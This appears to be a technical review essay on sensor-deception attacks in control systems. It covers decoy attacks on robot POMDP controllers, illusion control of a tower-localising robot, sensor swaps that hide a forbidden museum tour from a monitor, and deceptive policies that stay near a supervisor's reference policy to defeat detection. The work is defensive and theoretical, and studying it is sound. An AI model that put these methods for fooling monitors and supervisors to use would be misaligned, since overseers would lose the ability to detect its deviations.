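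The proof uses one of those problems, the knapsack problem. The goal is to choose items, each with a weight and a value, so that their total value is as large as possible and their total weight stays within a limit. The paper's instance has five items and a capacity of 7. Items 1, 2 and 4 together weigh exactly 7 and have a total value of 100, the maximum possible.

To turn this into an attack, the proof builds a small POMDP with one place for each item. From the start, the robot goes to place $i$ with probability $v_i/400$, where $v_i$ is the value of item $i$ and 400 is twice the sum of all the items' values. With the remaining probability of 1/2, it goes to a sixth place, marked ♣.

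| Item | Weight, and cost of replacing the reading | Value | Probability of arriving there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 2 | 30 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 4 | 50 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 5 | 60 | 0.15 |

In the five item places, action a leads to a harmless dead end and action b leads to the decoy. In ♣, these effects are swapped. The controller chooses a when the sensor reads an item place and b when it reads ♣, so without an attack the robot never reaches the decoy.

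The attacker can replace the reading of place i with that of ♣, at a cost equal to the item's weight. The robot then chooses b in place i and enters the decoy. Every other replacement has an infinite cost in the proof, though any cost above the budget would do. Packing an item therefore corresponds to replacing a reading, and the probability of reaching the decoy is the total value of the packed items divided by 400. For the best packing it is

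$$\frac{20 + 30 + 50}{2 \cdot 200} = \frac{100}{400} = 0.25.$$

An attacker who chose the replacements with the highest probability per unit of cost would take items 1, 2 and 3. Their total cost is 6, which leaves one unit of the budget, too little for another replacement. The robot would then reach the decoy with probability 0.225.

The same construction works for every set of weights and values, so a fast method for finding the best table would also solve every knapsack problem quickly.

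Knapsack problems are hard only when the numbers in them are large. With whole-number weights, one can work out the best value for each capacity from 0 upwards, adding one item at a time, which takes a few dozen steps for a capacity of 7. If every replacement cost the same, the attacker could pick the most likely places. So the proof leaves open whether the attacker's problem becomes easy when the costs are simple.

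Computing the attack is hard even when replacements are free. The attacker then in effect has to choose one command for each reading, which amounts to finding a memoryless policy. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites a result by Littman that finding the best such policy is NP-hard.

The difficulty arises even without costs, because the attacker's problem can encode 3-satisfiability, a standard NP-complete problem. The task in 3-satisfiability is to decide whether one set of answers can meet every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "x is yes, or y is no, or z is yes". To encode such a list, one can draw a map on which the robot starts at a random condition and passes up to three checkpoints, one for each part of that condition. All checkpoints for x, in every condition, produce the same reading, so the attacker's table makes the robot turn the same way at each of them,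 left for "yes" or right for "no". If the turn fits the condition, the robot goes to the decoy. Otherwise it continues to the next checkpoint, or to a dead end after the third. Some table therefore leads the robot to the decoy with probability 1 exactly when one set of answers meets all the conditions.

This difficulty does not arise if the attacker sees the robot's state and can choose a new falsification at every step. The attacker then faces an ordinary MDP, like the attacker in the arena for the grid robot's supervisor. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses this approach to bring a system to the attacker's target state as soon as possible.

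When a policy cannot observe the state, allowing it more memory makes the problem harder to solve. According to *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024), it is NP-complete to decide whether policies with a fixed, small memory can reach a target with probability arbitrarily close to 1. With unlimited memory, the question is undecidable, so no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

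Designers face the reverse of the attacker's problem when they decide which states a robot's sensors should tell apart. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026) describes a version in which the designer may use at most B different readings and wants some controller to keep the expected cost below a threshold. That problem is undecidable as well. B readings can be assigned to the states in finitely many ways, so the undecidability must come from the controllers, whose memory has no limit. The attacker's problem does not have this difficulty because its controller is fixed and finite, and in principle one could test every table.

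### The mixed-integer programme

Rahmani and colleagues avoid testing every table by writing the problem as a mixed-integer linear programme. It is like the linear programme for the arena, except that some variables must be whole numbers.

The binary variable $x_{o,o'}$ is 1 if the attacker's table replaces reading o with o′ and 0 otherwise, so $x_{o,o} = 1$ means that the reading stays the same. The continuous variable $z_{s,n,o}$ is the probability of reaching the decoy from system state s and controller node n if the table turns the true reading O(s) into o, and 0 otherwise.

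Written out in the notation used so far, the programme is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & z_{s_0,n_0,O(s_0)} \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{o,o'} c(o,o')\,x_{o,o'} \le B, \\
& x_{O(s_0),O(s_0)} = 1, \\
& z_{s,n,o} = x_{O(s),o} && \text{for every decoy state } s,\\
& z_{s,n,o} = x_{O(s),o} \sum_{s',o'} T(s' \mid s,\gamma(n,o))\; z_{s',\delta(n,o),o'} && \text{for every other state } s,
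\end{aligned}
$$

with every x equal to 0 or 1 and every z between 0 and 1.

The second constraint keeps the reading of the starting state true, because the robot knows where it starts and would recognise a false reading. The table has a single entry for that reading, so the reading stays true everywhere else too. A defender can add the same kind of constraint for any sensor the attacker can't tamper with, then solve the programme again to see how much protecting that sensor would help.

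The last constraint is the chain's equation, switched on or off by x. The sum on the right-hand side runs over all readings o′ the robot might receive in the next state s′. Only one contributes, because $z_{s',n',o'}$ is 0 for every o′ that the table doesn't produce there.

This constraint isn't linear, because it multiplies an unknown x by an unknown z. The paper therefore introduces a new variable l for each such product and ties it down with four inequalities:

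$$l \ge 0, \qquad l \le z, \qquad l \le x, \qquad l \ge z - (1 - x).$$

If x = 0, the first and third force l to be 0. If x = 1, the second and fourth force l to equal z. Since x can only be 0 or 1, l always equals the product, and replacing each product with its l makes the constraint linear.

A solver typically begins by ignoring the whole-number requirement, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear programme. The four inequalities then no longer force l to equal the product of x and z. With x = 0.5 and z = 0.8, for example, l can lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5, although the product is 0.4. The optimum of this linear programme is an upper bound on the success probability of any table. The solver then splits the problem in two, with some x set to 0 in one half and to 1 in the other, and computes a new bound for each. It can discard a half whose bound is below the success probability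 of a table it has already found.

Rahmani and colleagues point out that the programme is also useful when the solver runs out of time, because the best table found so far is a valid attack. However, that table gives a defender only a lower bound on the risk. A defender who wants a worst-case guarantee needs the solver's upper bound.

### Two rules missing from the printed programme

The programme as printed omits two rules that it needs. One is that each reading has exactly one replacement:

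$$\sum_{o'} x_{o,o'} = 1 \quad \text{for every reading } o.$$

The definition of α implies this, but none of the printed constraints does. Without this requirement, the attacker could set two entries for the same reading to 1, and the sum over o′ would count some outcomes twice.

The other omission concerns states that cannot reach the decoy. In the knapsack example, the robot never leaves the harmless dead end, so the equation for that state only requires its value to equal itself, as for the charging bay in the corridor. Because the programme maximises, it would set this value to 1 instead of the correct 0, and every run that ended in the dead end would count as a success. The computed best attack would then be to leave all the readings alone, with a supposed success probability of 1 when the true probability is 0.

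The linear programme for the arena avoids this problem by minimising the values, but minimising here would also select the least effective table. The objective therefore has to be a maximum, and a separate rule has to set the value of the dead ends to 0.

The printed formulation has these gaps, but the published results suggest that the code doesn't. For the knapsack example, the program correctly returned the replacements for items 1, 2 and 4.

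The reported size of this example also suggests that the code contained both rules. The example has nine states, three memory nodes and nine readings, which gives 9 × 3 × 9 = 243 variables z and 81 variables x. One product for each pair of z variables adds $243^2$ = 59,049, for a total of 59,373, which is the number reported. The printed constraints come to 236,441, made up of four inequalities for each product, 243 equations for the values, one constraint for the budget and one for the starting state. The paper reports 236,477, which is 36 more. One rule for each of the nine readings and a value of 0 for the dead end's 27 variables would account for the difference, though a matching count doesn't prove that the code contained them.

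Setting the obvious dead ends to 0 is enough for the paper's two examples. On the grid, the controller only commands "north" or "east". If a robot pushing against a wall can still slip sideways, it always has some chance of moving a cell closer to its goal in the north-east corner. It therefore ends in the goal or the hazardous cell with probability 1 under every table.

On other maps, the table itself can create a trap. Suppose a true reading sends the robot east, where it reaches the decoy with probability 0.6 and otherwise reaches an exit. A false reading would send it north into a wall, and it would stay there forever. The command "east" would lead out of that state, so it is not a dead end on the map. But under the false reading, the only constraint on its value is again that it equals itself, so the programme would set it to 1 and choose a useless attack over one that works 60% of the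 time.

One can check for this error by solving the chain's equations for the table that the programme returns, with the probability set to 0 in every state that cannot reach the decoy. If the result differs from the programme's probability, a trap has distorted the latter. One can also prevent the error by letting every step end the run with a small probability, such as 0.0001. The trap's value must then equal 0.9999 times itself, so it must be 0. For runs of up to 100 steps, this lowers the computed probabilities by at most 1%.

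### Results on the five-by-five grid

The robot in the main case study carries an item from the south-west corner of the grid to the north-east corner. The attacker's decoy is the hazardous cell in the centre. The controller commands "east" on the readings o0, o1, o4 and o6, and "north" on o2, o3 and o5. Each replacement evidently uses one unit of the budget, so the budget is the number of readings the attacker may alter.

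| Budget | Best replacements | Probability of reaching the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.085 |
| 1 | o1 → o3 | 0.720 |
| 2 | o1 → o5, o2 → o0 | 0.861 |
| 3 | o1 → o5, o2 → o0, o6 → o2 | 0.862 |
| 4 | o1 → o2, o2 → o6, o5 → o1, o6 → o3 | 0.864 |

A single replacement raises the probability more than eightfold. It makes the robot go north where o1 should have sent it east, and one of the resulting paths leads two cells east and then two cells north into the hazard. That path alone has probability $0.8^4$, or about 0.41, because each of its four moves goes as commanded with probability 0.8.

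The replacement is so effective because o1 lies on the robot's usual route. The attack can affect only runs in which the robot receives o1. This one false entry raises the probability by 0.635, so the robot must receive o1 in at least 63.5% of runs.

After that, the attacker can gain only from the 28% of runs that still miss the hazard. The second replacement makes the robot go east on o2 instead of north, which sends about half of those runs into the hazard. The third makes it go north on o6. Rahmani and colleagues trace its effect to paths through the blank cells near that sensor, and these paths have a combined probability of only about 0.001. The fourth adds about 0.002 to the probability of reaching the hazard, and a larger budget adds nothing.

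This ceiling exists partly because the controller never commands "south" or "west", and a false reading can only select a command that the controller already has. Once the robot has passed the hazard's row or column, it can therefore return only by slipping.

Even an attacker that could see the robot's position and choose between "north" and "east" separately in every cell would succeed with a probability of only about 0.90, given the same probabilities of slipping. The best table falls about four percentage points short of that because the attacker has to treat all cells with the same reading alike and can influence the robot's later moves only through the controller's memory.

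The replacements in the last row differ considerably from those above them but produce nearly the same commands. With a budget of 3, the robot goes north on o1 and o6 and east on o2. With a budget of 4, it does the same and also goes east on o5. The choice between false readings that produce the same command matters only if they leave the controller at different memory nodes. The attacker never changes o3 or o4 because it would gain nothing by doing so. On o4, for example, the robot already goes east, which suits the attacker.

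By these numbers, one sensor matters far more to a defender than the others, but we can't tell from them how much protecting it would help. An attacker who couldn't alter o1 would choose the best table for the remaining readings, and the paper doesn't report how well that table would perform.

### How far the method scales

Rahmani and colleagues also enlarge the grid in steps to 45 by 45 cells, keeping the same layout and number of sensors. The largest programme has more than 1.6 million variables and 6.2 million constraints, and a desktop-class machine with 32 GB of memory built and solved it within minutes.

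Nearly all of these variables stand for products. The programme includes them only for moves that the robot can make. The largest grid has about 8,000 such moves, including staying put at a wall. Each move requires 8 × 3 × 8 = 192 products, one for every combination of current reading, next memory node and next reading. The programme's size therefore grows in proportion to the number of cells and to the square of the number of readings.

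The problem is hard mainly because of the number of readings, but the experiment varies only the number of cells. All the grids have the same eight readings, so the attacker always chooses from the same two million tables. The smallest grid doesn't need the programme, because with a budget of 4 there are only 97,119 tables, and an ordinary computer can quickly test them all by solving 75 equations for each.

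With 30 sensors and a blank reading, there would be more than $10^{44}$ tables, and the 45-by-45 grid would need about 15 times as many variables as with eight readings. A solver might still solve the problem, because it can discard most tables without testing them, but the published experiments don't show whether it would.

The paper suggests heuristics, approximate solutions and a search for special cases that can be solved quickly. Rahmani's *Publications* still lists the paper as a preprint, with no later version or sequel.

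## Must the victim believe that all is well?

In the decoy model of Rahmani and colleagues, an attack succeeds as soon as the robot enters the decoy state, regardless of its sensor readings afterwards. Reaching that state is enough for an attacker who wants a collision. A thief who wants to steal a delivery robot also needs it to stop at the wrong address, which it will do only if its sensors indicate that it has arrived. An intruder in a museum needs the security system to record an ordinary visit, even though there is no robot to mislead.

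Controlling where the victim ends up is therefore a separate aim from controlling what it or its overseer believes at that point. In these models, a belief is only a stored estimate, such as a pair of coordinates, or a conclusion that a program draws from the sensor record.

### Plausible estimates and illusions

LaValle, Center and colleagues (2024), in *From Virtual Reality to the Emerging Discipline of Perception Engineering*, define the terms that later work uses. A "producer" changes the surroundings of a "receiver" to change what the receiver perceives. The receiver uses its own model of the world to work out which states fit its readings. Its estimate is plausible if at least one state fits. An illusion is a plausible estimate that doesn't match the real state.

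In one experiment, researchers triggered a robot vacuum cleaner's wall sensor where there was no wall. The robot reported that it had finished cleaning a room smaller than the real one. The attack aimed only to create this false belief, and it didn't matter where the robot stopped.

An illusion can also fail later. Suppose one robot stands in the doorway between two rooms while a second robot maps one of the rooms and records the doorway as a wall. If the first robot then leaves and the second returns, the second finds open floor where its map has a wall. No state in its model fits both readings, so its estimate becomes implausible.

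Such illusions can also be benign. In *Reality as a simulation of reality*, Shell and O'Kane (2019) study robots that create a "convincing illusion" for another robot, so that engineers can test the second robot in conditions they can't provide directly.

### A robot that locates itself by three towers

*Optimal Control of Sensor-Induced Illusions on Robotic Agents* (Medici, LaValle and Sakçak, 2025) turns these definitions into a control problem. A robot moves on a plane and measures the signals of three towers whose positions it knows. At distance d from a tower with signal strength s, the reading is s/(1 + d²). The robot assumes that s has its usual value, so each reading places the robot on a circle around the tower it came from. If the readings are true, the three circles meet at the robot's position.

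The producer controls the strength of the signals. A signal five times as strong as usual makes a tower 7 units away seem only 3 units away. But if the producer changes just one signal, the three circles generally no longer meet at one point, so the estimate is implausible.

LaValle and colleagues overstate the case when they write that with three towers any small change has this effect. In the model of Medici and colleagues, a producer who adjusts all three signals together can move the meeting point anywhere on the plane. Most combinations of signals fit no position, but exactly one fits each false position.

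The producer's strategy must meet two conditions at some step N:

- The robot's real position is the producer's goal.
- The robot's estimate equals the robot's own goal, and has been plausible at every step so far.

Among the strategies that achieve this, the producer looks for the one with the lowest cost.

The second condition also keeps the robot in place. Let $x_k$ be the robot's real position at step k, $\hat{x}_k$ its estimate and g its own goal. The robot follows the rule

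$$x_{k+1} = x_k + K\,(g - \hat{x}_k),$$

with K = 0.3 in the simulations, so each move covers 30% of the distance that seems to remain. The robot stands still only when its estimate equals its goal. If the producer brought it to the right place with any other estimate, it would move on at the next step.

### How the illusion becomes a standard control problem

Write $e_k = g - \hat{x}_k$ for the remaining distance as it appears to the robot, and $u_k$ for the change that the producer makes to the estimate. Then

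$$x_{k+1} = x_k + K e_k, \qquad e_{k+1} = e_k - u_k.$$

The towers no longer appear in these equations. Because the producer can create any possible estimate with some combination of signals, it can choose $u_k$ first and work out the signals afterwards. The equations now form a linear system in which $e_k$ acts like a velocity. The producer can't move the robot directly, but by setting this velocity it can bring both x and e to the values it wants.

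The linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control engineering tool for such systems, minimises the sum, over all steps, of the squared distance from the producer's goal, the squared apparent distance from the robot's goal and the squared changes to the estimate. It computes each change from the current x and e by a fixed rule. Under this rule both distances shrink towards 0 but reach it only in the limit, so a simulation has to stop when they are small enough.

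In the first simulation, the robot starts at (20, 30) and heads for (40, 40), while the producer wants it at (0, 0). With the paper's settings, the producer's first change moves the estimate to about (48, 55), beyond the robot's goal. The robot seems to have overshot, so it turns back towards the producer's goal.

The run ends at step 31, when the estimate is within 0.005 units of the robot's goal. This stopping test checks only the estimate, so a robot that had really reached its own goal would also pass. But the published settings imply that the robot's real position is by then within 0.006 units of the producer's goal, so the attack meets both conditions.

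### A robot that rejects sudden jumps

In that first step the estimate jumps by almost 38 units, although the robot has moved less than 7. Medici and colleagues therefore add an "advanced receiver", which accepts a new estimate only if it lies within a box around the previous one. A single jump out of the box makes the estimate implausible for the rest of the run.

The producer now has to limit its changes, and the regulator's rule does not account for limits. So the producer plans about ten steps ahead by solving a quadratic programme, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. It applies only the first planned change, then plans again from the new position. The second simulation succeeds this way but takes 64 steps.

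The limit appears to be one unit per step in each coordinate, which makes the robot take a long detour. At the start, its goal seems to be 20 units further east. The producer can reduce that apparent distance by only 1 unit per step, and at each step the robot moves east by 30% of the apparent distance. It travels at least 0.3 × (20 + 19 + ... + 1) = 63 units east before it can turn back, reaching an east coordinate of 83, more than twice that of its own goal.

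This check is flawed because it ignores the robot's own commands. The first command moves the robot 6 units east and 3 north, so the true reading would fall outside a one-unit box even with no attacker. A better check would centre the box on the position the command should produce. The producer could then add at most one unit of error per step in each coordinate, so it would need at least 40 steps to put the real and estimated positions the required 40 units apart in both directions. Medici and colleagues list more accurate motion models as future work.

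They also assume that the producer sees the robot's real position and the robot's estimate of it at every step, and that the robot's only defence against false signals is the plausibility check. A producer with less information would have to infer the estimate it is trying to control.

### Hiding a forbidden route from a monitor

In *Optimal Sensor Deception to Deviate from an Allowed Itinerary*, by Rahmani and colleagues, the attacker moves through a graph of rooms connected by doors, and the victim is a monitor that only watches. Occupancy sensors report when someone enters or leaves a room, and beam sensors report when someone passes through a door. One automaton describes the permitted tours, and another describes the forbidden tours that the attacker wants to be able to take. After a tour, the monitor checks whether the sensor record fits a permitted one. The paper assumes that this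 check is always correct when nobody has tampered with the sensors.

Before the tour, the intruder chooses a fixed table that replaces some sensor events by others, as in the decoy model. Let O(r) be the record that tour r normally produces, and $O_A(r)$ the record it produces under table A. The table is deceptive if

$$\text{for every forbidden tour } r \text{ there is a permitted tour } r' \text{ with } O_A(r) = O(r').$$

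In one small case, the intruder is allowed to walk only to room E but wants to reach room A. On the way to room A, the intruder crosses beam 3 and sets off occupancy sensor 1. The computed table replaces these two events with those of beam 4 and occupancy sensor 3, which a walk to room E would produce.

The paper's opening example uses the floor plan of the Green Vault, a museum in Germany from which thieves stole jewels in 2019. Each room has an occupancy sensor, and visitors may take either of two tours. The intruder wants to take a third. Swapping three pairs of sensors (3 with 10, 4 with 9, and 5 with 8) makes the third tour produce the same sensor record as a permitted one. Each swap has a cost of 2, so the attack has a total cost of 6.

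The condition resembles stealthiness in the 2020 model without probabilities, where the supervisor may receive only sequences that could occur without an attacker. In that model, stealth restricts an attacker who wants to cause damage. The intruder here can already walk anywhere, so stealth is its only goal.

The definition doesn't require that permitted tours still look permitted after the swap, though. The table applies to everyone, so an honest visitor may produce a record that looks forbidden. An intruder who doesn't want to draw attention to the sensors would need to add this requirement.

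### Why the cheapest table is hard to find

Rahmani and colleagues state that finding a minimum-cost deceptive table is NP-hard. Their proof starts from the directed multi-cut problem, which is to find the smallest set of one-way streets whose closure separates given pairs of places. They replace each street with two parallel lanes, one blue and one red. Routes are permitted if they use only blue lanes and forbidden otherwise. Disguising a red lane as its blue twin has a cost of 1, and no other change is possible. They claim that the minimum cost of a deceptive table equals the size of the smallest cut.

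As printed, this fails on a map with only two streets, one after the other. Closing either street separates the ends, so the smallest cut has size 1. But a forbidden route may use the red lane of either street, so the intruder has to disguise both streets.

The result itself still holds, because the intruder's problem, like the decoy problem, can encode 3-satisfiability. Each yes-or-no question has a sensor event that the intruder can change only to "yes" or "no". Each condition has one forbidden route, which triggers the events of the condition's questions in turn, and permitted routes whose records contain every combination of answers that meets the condition. All the routes for a condition begin with an event that identifies it and that the intruder can't change. A deceptive table then exists exactly when some set of answers meets all the conditions.

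Even checking a given table can be difficult. In the decoy model, this can be done by solving a set of linear equations. Here, one must check that every altered record of a forbidden tour is also the record of some permitted tour. Rahmani and colleagues reduce this to language inclusion between two nondeterministic automata, which is PSPACE-complete in general, so no fast method is known.

### The exact algorithm

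Their algorithm finds the minimum-cost table in two stages. The first builds an automaton accepting every record that no permitted tour produces. This automaton may have exponentially many states, because each state represents a set of places and tour stages that fit the record so far.

The second stage is an integer linear programme that minimises the cost of the table. Binary variables describe the table, and a constraint missing from the printed decoy programme gives each event exactly one replacement. Another binary variable, $a_{q,p}$, must be 1 if some walk brings the automaton of forbidden tours to state p while its altered record brings the first automaton to state q. The starting pair has the value 1, and so must every pair that can be reached in one move from a pair with the value 1. If p completes a forbidden tour and q means that the record fits no permitted tour, then $a_{q,p}$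 must be 0.

Rahmani and colleagues test this on a grid of rooms with 14 occupancy sensors, which produce 28 different events. Changing any event costs 1.

| Permitted tours | Forbidden tours | Cheapest table | Time to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 9 changes | 31 seconds |
| 18 | 2 | 17 changes | 35 seconds |
| 18 | 4 | none exists | 42 seconds |

With 28 events there are about 3 × 10⁴⁰ possible tables, too many to test one by one. Building each programme took another 8 or 9 seconds.

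A smaller case shows why there may be no solution. The last move of the forbidden tour sets off one sensor event, while the last move of every permitted tour sets off two at the same time. A table can replace one event with another but can't add or suppress one, so the records can't match. The paper leaves attackers who can suppress events, for example by jamming a sensor, to future work.

### Deceiving a controller and deceiving a monitor

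The robot in the illusion model acts on its false estimate, so the producer has to steer the robot through that estimate. Every change affects both the robot's next move and its later beliefs, and the conflict between these effects causes the long detour in the second simulation. The museum's monitor takes no action that affects the tour, so the intruder follows the same route whether or not the sensors are altered, and the table only has to make the record acceptable.

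Neither model contains probabilities. The illusion model's advanced receiver represents disturbances only as a range of possible positions, and in the simulations the robot moves exactly as commanded. A strategy therefore either works from a given start or doesn't. In the museum model, a table that hides nine of ten forbidden tours doesn't count as deceptive, even if the intruder would rarely take the tenth.

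This strictness hardly limits an intruder who chooses the route, because they can drop the tenth tour from the list and look for a table that hides the rest. An intruder whose movements were partly random, like the grid robot that slips sideways, couldn't rule out the tenth tour, so maximising the probability of an acceptable record would make more sense.

Adding probabilities also makes plausibility a matter of degree. Medici and colleagues point out that if a robot's estimate gives every position on the plane some positive probability, no position is impossible and every estimate counts as plausible. LaValle and colleagues suggest a threshold on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the robot's prediction and what its latest reading implies. For two probability distributions P and Q, this is

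$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

the average logarithm of how much more likely an outcome y is under P than under Q. It is 0 when the two are identical and infinite when P allows an outcome that Q rules out.

Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2019), in *Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control*, use the same measure for an agent that deceives a monitor without tampering with any sensors. A supervisor gives the agent a reference policy and watches its movements but not its actions. The agent has its own task to complete with at least a set probability, and it chooses the policy that achieves this with paths that diverge least from those of the reference policy.

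In one example, the reference action leads to a certain state with probability 0.1, and the agent's goal is to reach that state with probability 0.2. A second action always leads there, but taking it every time gives a divergence of 2.30 from the reference. The best deceptive policy takes the second action with probability 0.11 and the reference action otherwise, which lowers the divergence to 0.04.

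According to *Simulator-Driven Deceptive Control via Path Integral Approach* (2023), a small divergence limits every statistical test the supervisor could use by setting a minimum for the sum of its false-alarm and miss rates. A test that ignores the evidence has a sum of 1. In the example, the best test on a single run has a sum of 0.9 against the deceptive policy and 0.1 against an agent that always takes the other action.

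The supervisor can respond by choosing a different reference policy. In Karabag and colleagues' example, a third action never leads to the state the agent wants. If the supervisor prescribes that action, a single visit to the state proves that the agent has deviated, and the divergence is infinite.

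## What really separates a decoy attack from an unsafe-state attack?

Rahmani and colleagues distinguish their decoy attack from earlier work by its aim. They describe the attacks of Meira-Góes and colleagues as maximising the probability that the system becomes unsafe, whereas theirs maximises the probability that the robot lands in a decoy state. Meira-Góes and colleagues' 2019 attack can be computed in polynomial time, while the decoy problem is NP-complete, but the change of aim does not cause this difference in difficulty.

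Both attackers maximise the probability of reaching a set of target states, and that probability doesn't depend on why the states were chosen. In the decoy model, the target can be any set of states. Rahmani and colleagues mention that an attacker could use their method to lead a system into a hazardous state, and the decoy in their grid experiment is the hazardous cell that the robot should avoid. Their main experiment is therefore also an unsafe-state attack. Unlike the robot in the 2019 paper, however, theirs sometimes enters the hazardous cell without any attack.

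### Exchanging the targets

If the target caused the difficulty, swapping the two targets would move the difficulty from one model to the other. Neither paper tries this, but the result follows from their definitions.

The 2019 arena's linear programme needs two changes to model a decoy attack. Attacker vertices where the plant is in a decoy state now have the value 1, and unsafe vertices no longer do. An unsafe vertex's only exit in the arena is already a loop, so minimising the values sets it to 0, and a crash on the way to the decoy counts as a failure for the attacker. The number of vertices stays the same, so the computation still takes polynomial time. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) restates the general result behind this, which holds for any target set in an MDP.

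The two-by-two grid shows how little changes. Suppose the robot's supervisor is R1, the attacker has compromised "east", and the decoy is the northern cell. If the robot first moves north, it has arrived. If it moves east, erasing the report would send it into the obstacle, so the attacker passes the report on and the robot returns to its starting cell. The attacker's chance of success v satisfies

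$$v = \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot v,$$

which is the same equation as for the obstacle, with the roles of "north" and "east" exchanged. The value is again 1. Here the attacker doesn't need to falsify anything, because the robot eventually visits the northern cell anyway.

The exchange works only if the dead ends are unsafe plant states, as in the 2019 paper's worked example. Under the paper's broader printed formula, erasing a single report would usually count as reaching an unsafe state, so most decoy attacks would fail as soon as they began.

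Conversely, relabelling the decoy in the knapsack proof as a collision makes the target of the 2025 problem an unsafe state. The costs, probabilities and controller stay the same, so the proof still holds and the problem is still NP-complete. The relabelled example also meets the 2019 paper's requirement that the controller be safe without an attack, because the robot never enters the target state when its sensor readings are correct.

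### Paying before the run

The problem is hard because the 2025 attacker must commit to its replacements before the run. Every replacement counts against its budget in advance, and it must replace a given reading the same way everywhere. Either rule alone can make the problem hard.

In the knapsack example, every place has its own reading, so the attacker can treat each place differently, and only the budget makes the problem hard. With an unlimited budget, the attacker would replace the readings of all five item places and reach the decoy with probability 0.5. With a budget of 7, it must choose which readings to replace before it knows where the robot will go, and the best choice succeeds with probability 0.25.

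Suppose instead that only the readings actually falsified counted against the attacker's budget, which was 7 units in each run. The robot visits only one of the places, and no replacement uses more than 5 units, so the budget would always cover the one the attacker needed. Its chance of success would be 0.5, and there would be no packing problem.

On longer runs, such an attacker would have to keep track of its remaining budget. If every replacement uses one unit and the budget is 4, recording the remaining units makes the decision process at most five times as large. This approach becomes impractical when the budget is very large.

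Seeing the robot's state doesn't help if the attacker must buy access to each sensor beforehand. In the knapsack example, an attacker who could watch the robot and choose every false reading during the run would still have to select sensors within its budget, and the best choice would again be 1, 2 and 4. The 2019 attacker doesn't have to make this choice, because the set of compromised events is given and using them doesn't draw on a budget.

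### One reading at two places

The rule that a reading always has the same replacement can also halve the attacker's chance of success. Suppose a robot ends up at place L or place R, each with probability 1/2, and both places produce a green reading. The controller takes the robot home on green, chooses action a on red, and chooses action b on blue. To reach the decoy, the robot must take a at L and b at R. At either place, the other of these two actions leads into a ditch.

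A fixed table can turn green into red, which succeeds at L, or into blue, which succeeds at R. Either way, the robot reaches the decoy with probability 1/2. An attacker who sees the robot's place and chooses the false reading to match succeeds with probability 1. If k equally likely places share a reading but each needs a different action, the best fixed table succeeds with probability 1/k.

The 2019 attacker could also fix its strategy in a table before the run, but the table has an entry for each attacker vertex, so the attacker can treat the same event differently at different vertices. The important difference is therefore what the attacker can respond to during the run, not when it plans.

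Robot controllers that choose each action from the latest reading alone are known to have the same limitation. In an example from Kaelbling (1996), an agent trying to reach a printer needs infinitely many steps on average under every deterministic controller of this kind. According to *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022), such controllers can perform arbitrarily worse than the best controller with memory.

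The loss is often smaller in practice. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) describes a method by Cohen and Parmentier that uses mixed-integer programming to find memoryless policies. On a large set of test problems, these policies came within 20% of the best possible value in 60% of cases.

### Hardness without a budget

A low chance of success doesn't by itself make the best table hard to find. In the example with L and R, only the entry for green matters, so the attacker can try each replacement. The problem becomes hard when there are many readings and the best replacement for one depends on the replacements for the others.

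The map with checkpoints is a case of this kind in which replacements are free. Littman's result on memoryless policies, from 1994, leads to the same conclusion. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, list the problem of finding the best deterministic memoryless controller as NP-complete, and also credit earlier work by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis. To apply the result to sensor attacks, one has to show that an attacker with free replacements can imitate any such controller. The 2025 paper doesn't do this, but a short construction is enough:

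1. Take any POMDP and add one new reading for each action. No state produces these readings.
2. Give the robot a controller with a single memory node that carries out action a whenever it receives the new reading for a.
3. Make every replacement free.
4. Add a new starting state with its own reading, from which every action leads to the old starting state. This is necessary because the attacker may not alter the reading at the start.

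Replacing an old reading with an action's new reading now has the same effect as choosing that action. The best table therefore achieves the same probability as the best deterministic memoryless policy, and a fast method for finding the table would also find the policy.

Littman's result is usually stated for costs or rewards. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* uses the same encoding as the map with checkpoints to prove that the result also holds for the probability of reaching a target. The decoy problem therefore stays NP-hard even when the budget doesn't limit the attacker, whether the target is a decoy or an unsafe state.

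Rahmani and colleagues suggest approximate solutions as future work, and the map with checkpoints might seem to favour them. The robot goes to one of the conditions at random. With 100 conditions, the best table succeeds with probability 1 if some set of answers meets them all, and at most 0.99 otherwise. Near-perfect tables may be hard to find, but good ones are easy to find because, if each condition involves three different questions, answering every question by a coin toss meets seven conditions out of eight on average.

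This easy option disappears if the map places the conditions one after another, so that the robot has to pass all of them to reach the decoy. Every table then succeeds with probability either 0 or 1. A fast method that guaranteed even 1% of the best possible probability would have to find a perfect table whenever one existed, and would therefore solve 3-satisfiability. This agrees with *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011), which proves that a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best memoryless policy only if P = NP. Good approximations may still exist for particular kinds of maps.

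Letting the attacker randomise doesn't make the problem easy either. Suppose the wrong action at L or R left the robot where it was instead of sending it into the ditch. An attacker who chose red or blue by coin toss at every step would eventually succeed with probability 1, while a fixed table would still succeed with probability 1/2. But the attacker would also have to find the best probabilities, which Vlassis and colleagues prove is NP-hard even for a controller that receives no readings and draws its action from the same distribution at every step. In one of their constructions, the best probabilities depend on square roots of the costs. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) likewise lists finding a randomised memoryless policy in a POMDP as NP-hard.

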